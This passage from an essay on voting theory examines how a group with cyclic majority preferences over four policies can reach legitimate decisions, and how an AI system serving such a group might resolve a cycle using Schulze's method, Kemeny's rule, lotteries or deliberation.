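But none of these rules elects c. Policy b beats c 20–7 and also beats d, the only policy that c beats, so it is hard to argue for c over b. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method also agree that both a and b rank above c, as they do in only eight of the 24 possible rankings. The ballots determine that part of the ranking, but the rest depends on the choice of rule. Riker's conclusion is therefore too strong for this group, which has a collective will, though an incomplete one.

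### If the rules usually agree

In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) argues that cycles and manipulation are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to undermine democracy. Riker's examples show only that reasonable rules can disagree. In real electorates, people's rankings are at least mildly correlated, and Mackie finds that reasonable rules then tend to pick the same winner.

Public elections support Mackie's reply that cycles are rare, since they almost always have a Condorcet winner. Small online polls lack one far more often, so the reply is less reassuring for an AI system that serves small groups choosing among many options. The rarity of cycles in other groups also gives the 27 voters, whose cycles run through all four policies, no reason to accept b.

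Riker's second argument is aimed at groups that adopt one rule and define their will as its output. He argues that voters can misreport their rankings and organizers can choose the options, so nobody can be sure that the output reflects what people really prefer. Dowding reports Mackie's objection that Riker moves from "we sometimes can't be sure" to "we can never be sure". The objection is fair. Two false ballots can make b win under ranked pairs, but that is no reason to distrust a result that twenty false ballots would not change.

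### If the losers get an answer

Another reply doesn't assume that the group had a will before the vote. John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn argue in *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014) that a group with conflicting aims can still make legitimate decisions if it gives reasons for them. A developer would then have to justify b to the voters, but wouldn't have to prove that b was their will all along.

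Which policies can be justified depends heavily on what counts as a justification. Döring and colleagues describe a weak standard, under which a policy is defensible if some chain of majorities leads from it to each policy that beats it, however small those majorities are. All four policies meet this standard, even c. Its supporters can answer the 20 voters who prefer b to c by pointing out that majorities prefer c to d, d to a and a to b. But the smallest of those majorities has only 16 voters, so this is a poor answer to 20. Immunity rules out such answers, and only b and d satisfy it. Someone who thinks majorities should be added together can still justify a.

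Riker could correctly reply that the group has replaced a disagreement about rules with a disagreement about standards of justification. But publishing a reason limits what the developer can do next time, while announcing only the winner doesn't. If the developer adopts d and tells c's supporters that their 17 votes cannot override majorities of 18 and 19, it has to apply the same principle later when doing so helps c's supporters.

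### If the group agreed on the rule first

People often accept a result they dislike because they accepted the procedure beforehand. Debian's members adopted Schulze's method in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16. Later adopters listed by Schulze include the Gentoo Foundation in 2005, the Spanish city of Silla, which chose it for referendums in 2016, and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, in 2017. By October 2026, more than 200 organizations with over four million members used the method. According to Schulze, that is more than the combined total for all other single-winner methods that always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists.

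If the 27 voters had made such an agreement, b would win and the other groups would have a much weaker complaint, because they accepted the rule without knowing whom it would help, and it could as easily have helped them. Nobody has to claim that b was the group's will before the count. Riker's second premise also matters less, because the rule's authority comes from the agreement and not from the ballots.

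How much authority a resolved ranking has depends on how far the group agreed to the rule that produced it. Debian had about 1,000 members in 2003, and roughly one in six voted on the change to its voting rule. Swedish organizations with more than two million members in total use Schulze's method through a single decision tool, VoteIT, and some of them may have chosen the software without thinking much about the voting rule. An AI developer who sets a default rule for thousands of groups should be careful about treating their continued use of the product as consent to that rule.

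### Choosing the rule by a rule

Suppose the 27 voters try to agree on a rule by voting after they have seen the results. A vote for Kemeny's rule is then a vote for a, a vote for Schulze's method is a vote for b, and a vote for ranked pairs is a vote for d. Kemeny's rule beats Schulze's method 16–11, Schulze's method beats ranked pairs 15–12, and ranked pairs beats Kemeny's rule 18–9, so the majority preferences over the rules also form a cycle.

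If only these three rules are on the ballot, all three drop the smallest majority and select ranked pairs. Adding a fourth rule that would elect c makes the voters' rankings of the rules match their original rankings of the policies. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method then each select themselves, so this vote doesn't settle which rule to use.

Experts face this problem too. In 2010, 22 specialists at a workshop voted on the best rule for electing a town's mayor. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports that they used approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of options, because somebody suggested it and nobody proposed an alternative. Approval voting won with 15 approvals. Instant runoff received 10, Copeland's rule 9 and Kemeny's rule 8. The list of 18 rules included neither Schulze's method nor ranked pairs.

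Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose using the ballots to choose the voting rule. Their method randomly splits the voters into two sets, applies each candidate rule to both, and counts how many pairs of alternatives the two resulting rankings order differently (a tie counts as half a disagreement). It repeats this over many splits and picks the rule with the fewest disagreements on average. The idea is that a good rule should give nearly the same ranking if the group voted again with different members.

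In one of their examples, a third of the voters rank abc, a third acb and a third bca. Ranking by most first places nearly always puts c last in both halves, since no one ranks it first. Ranking by fewest last places tends to give contradictory results in the two halves. Each alternative comes last equally often overall, so if c has more than its share of last places in one half, it has less in the other. The method therefore picks ranking by most first places.

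On ballots generated from Mallows's model, Kemeny's rule was the most consistent, as the theory predicts. On real rankings of telescope proposals, it did clearly worse than Borda, though the program had only 15 minutes per split to search for the Kemeny ranking. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings for both halves in every split tested, but it was not always the same rule.

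This gives a group useful evidence and makes it harder for a powerful member to change the rule for personal advantage. But it doesn't end the regress, because someone still has to choose the candidate rules and the measure of disagreement, and decide that consistency is what matters. Impossibility theorems apply here too. Berker and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can treat all voters alike, respond symmetrically when every ballot is reversed, and always preserve monotonicity. Even if every candidate rule is monotonic, voters who move a policy up their ballots may change which rule the method picks and so push the policy down in the result.

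Consistency is also a poor test of fairness to minorities. If 60% of a large electorate submit the same ranking, nearly every random half will contain a majority with that ranking. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method will then look almost perfectly consistent, however badly that ranking serves the other 40%.

A group can stop the regress in practice by agreeing on a rule before anyone knows the ballots, for a fixed period, and with a known way to replace it. This prevents people from choosing a rule for the winner it produces, which they otherwise tend to do. Berker and colleagues cite studies in which voters preferred the rules that benefited their own candidates. Agreeing in advance won't satisfy someone who wants the rule to follow from the preferences alone.

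### From an elected board to an AI system

Riker rejected the idea of a popular will but still defended elections. As Dowding explains, Riker thought their purpose was to let voters remove bad officials. Elections can do this without a coherent common will, as long as oppressive or incompetent officials are more likely to lose office than good ones, which gives all officials a reason to behave better.

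An AI system doesn't stand for reelection, but its principals could vote every year on whether to keep it, with someone other than the system or its developer counting the ballots. The vote would mainly motivate the developer, who could lose the contract. With only two options, all three completion rules reduce to majority rule, so this is the one decision about the system to which Riker's first premise doesn't apply, at least until the group has to choose among several replacements.

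The other defenses weaken when a system acts continuously. Losers can read the reasons for a board's ten decisions a year, but nobody will read the reasons for a million, so the group would have to check a random sample and let anyone demand the reply to a particular complaint. Prior agreement is also a weaker defense, because people who share a general-purpose AI system can't foresee most of the questions it will settle by the same rule, whereas Debian's members knew roughly what kinds of questions their organization voted on.

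A board's members can also take into account that a proposal has angry opponents and lukewarm supporters, and they can trade votes, giving way on one question in return for support on another. A system that takes each question separately and carries out the winning option allows neither. Over many decisions, this could matter more than how the system resolves cycles.

### When the same majority always wins

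If more than half the voters submit the same ranking, they form a majority on every pair, so there is no cycle. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method then all return that ranking. Suppose that 16 of the 27 voters rank abcd and the other 11 rank dcba. The result is abcd, as it would be if the 11 had not voted. This may be acceptable in a single vote, but if the same 16 people agree on every question, the other 11 never affect a result.

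Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, study a rule that Kemeny proposed in 1959 alongside the famous one. It squares each voter's distance from the group ranking before adding, so it costs much more to move further from a voter who is already far away. Kemeny's rule behaves like a median, and this one behaves like a mean. The two blocs of 16 and 11 disagree on all six pairs. If the group ranking is x swaps away from abcd, it is 6 − x away from dcba, and the total is

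16x² + 11(6 − x)²

This is 396 when x = 0, 240 when x = 2 and 243 when x = 3. The rule's ranking therefore agrees with the larger bloc on four pairs and the smaller bloc on two, roughly in proportion to their sizes. Lederer and colleagues prove that the rule always splits the pairs this way when there are only two different rankings, and that it is the only rule that does so while satisfying neutrality, reinforcement and a continuity condition.

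With more than two rankings, the guarantee is weaker. If a share s of the voters submit the same ranking, its distance from the result is at most √((1 − s)/s) times the largest possible distance. This bound is uninformative when s is one half or less, but for long menus, another bound ensures that the result never completely reverses a ranking submitted by more than a quarter of the voters.

The squared rule suits a list that people will use from top to bottom, such as a hiring committee's list when candidates may decline. It also suits a user who wants to sort hotels by price and reviews with weights of 60% and 40%, since Kemeny's rule would sort by price alone. It is less suitable when the group will adopt only one policy. In the example, five rankings tie at x = 2, and one of them (cabd) starts with c, which nobody ranks first. The rule can also fail to elect a Condorcet winner, so it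 is not a completion rule. For the original 27 ballots, it returns abcd with a total of 196, ahead of dabc with 215, even though 18 voters prefer d to a.

If the system makes many similar decisions, it can divide them among the voters' favorites. Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice does this exactly, but a developer who has only pairwise comparisons doesn't know the first choices. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use the comparisons to limit how many first places each policy could have. Everyone who ranks a policy first votes for it in every comparison, so it can't have more first places than it has votes in its worst comparison. Their method gives each policy a probability proportional to its votes in that comparison.

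| Policy | First places | Votes in its worst comparison | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 9 | 24% |
| b | 11 | 11 | 30% |
| c | 2 | 7 | 19% |
| d | 5 | 10 | 27% |

In the last two columns, each policy is guaranteed at least 27/37, or 73%, of the share that its first places would justify. The drawback is that c gets 19%, even though only two voters rank it first and 20 prefer b to it. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always both give every first choice some part of its proportional share and choose a Condorcet winner with certainty. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, the method gave every first choice on average at least 49% of its share, while ordinary RLHF and Nash learning gave some nothing. However, people preferred the method's picks to random ones only 60% of the time, compared with about 78% for the other two.

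A single policy for everyone can't be divided like this, but minorities can have a veto over it. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) criticize the Habermas Machine for using Schulze's method, which they call "inherently majoritarian". They propose the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition can block a policy if the share of the menu that all its members prefer to that policy is larger than the share of voters outside the coalition.

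With the blocs of 16 and 11, the smaller one can block a, and the larger one can block c and d. This leaves only b, the larger bloc's second choice, which looks like a sensible compromise. In the original election, seven of the 27 voters rank b last. They prefer 75% of the policies to it, slightly more than the 74% of voters outside their coalition, so they can block b, Schulze's winner. Ten voters can block c in the same way, while a and d survive. Policy d is therefore the only one that is both immune and safe from a veto, but b would also be safe from a veto if one of those seven voters had ranked it one place higher.

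This approach gives a lot of power to whoever writes the options, because a coalition's power depends on what share of them it likes. Chooi and colleagues accept this deliberately. Suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, independence of clones helps the insult win, because the 99 neutral statements count as one. Under the proportional veto, the minority can block the insult because they prefer the other 99% of the options. This protection fails if most of the statements the model writes are insults.

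### What a system could do when it meets a cycle

The most obvious option is to follow the rule the group agreed on. The result is immediate, anyone can predict it from the ballots, and neither the system nor its developer has any discretion. But the system then acts just as firmly on a narrow result as on a clear one, even if one changed ballot would have produced a different winner. A group might accept this for a decision it can reverse next month, but should be much more reluctant if the decision is permanent.

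A more cautious system would act only where the three rules agree, so it would never impose a winner that depends on the choice among them. But their agreement does not always indicate strong support. In the 23-voter election, all three elected B although a majority preferred A. With the 27 voters, they agree only that a and b are better than c. If c is the current policy, the system would have to leave it in place, although all three rules rank it below both a and b. Letting the system switch to either a or b would avoid this, but would also let it choose between them. Consulting more rules would also reduce how often the system can act.

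The system could also draw lots. No faction then wins just because the developer chose a particular rule, and over many decisions several groups can get some of what they want. The choice of lottery still affects the odds: a maximal lottery gives b a 53% chance and c none, while drawing a random ballot gives b 41% and c 7%. Only the random ballot helps a permanent minority, because a maximal lottery always elects the favorite of any group with more than half the votes. A lottery offers the losers much less when the group decides only once. The system has to draw once and keep to the result, or it could start carrying out a and switch to d the next day.

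Finally, the system could tell the group about the cycle and return the question, which is a good option when the stakes are high. Members can explain how much they care, which their rankings don't show, and propose a fifth policy that more of them could accept. The system should return all four policies and let people add to them, because it could steer the result by offering only two. Members also need to discuss the policies with one another. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, criticizes the Habermas Machine for overemphasizing agreement and confining people to producing and rating opinions in private. Asking the 27 to rank the same four policies again would have the same fault, and would probably produce the same cycle.

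Returning the question to the group also takes time, and an AI system that is already running has to follow some policy in the meantime. This will usually be the current policy, so its supporters benefit from any delay and may be able to cause one. Suppose that b is the current policy and that 15 voters have these preferences: 7 abc, 3 cab and 5 bac. Policy a beats b 10–5 and c 12–3, so it should replace b. But if the five bac voters report bca, c beats a 8–7 and there is a cycle. All three completion rules drop that one-vote majority and still elect a. A system that returns every cycle to the group would keep b in the meantime, although two-thirds of the voters want to replace it. Under a maximal lottery, the misreport would backfire, because b would have only a 7% chance of winning and c, the five voters' last choice, would have a 33% chance.

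A deadline removes most of this advantage. Before the first vote, the group could agree that its chosen rule decides anything easily reversed, and that the system returns a cycle only when the decision would be hard to undo. They could also agree that if the cycle remains after, say, a month, the same rule decides. The five voters could then delay a for a month but could not stop it. If waiting is harmful, the group could let the rule's winner take effect provisionally while the discussion continues, provided the system can still undo it.
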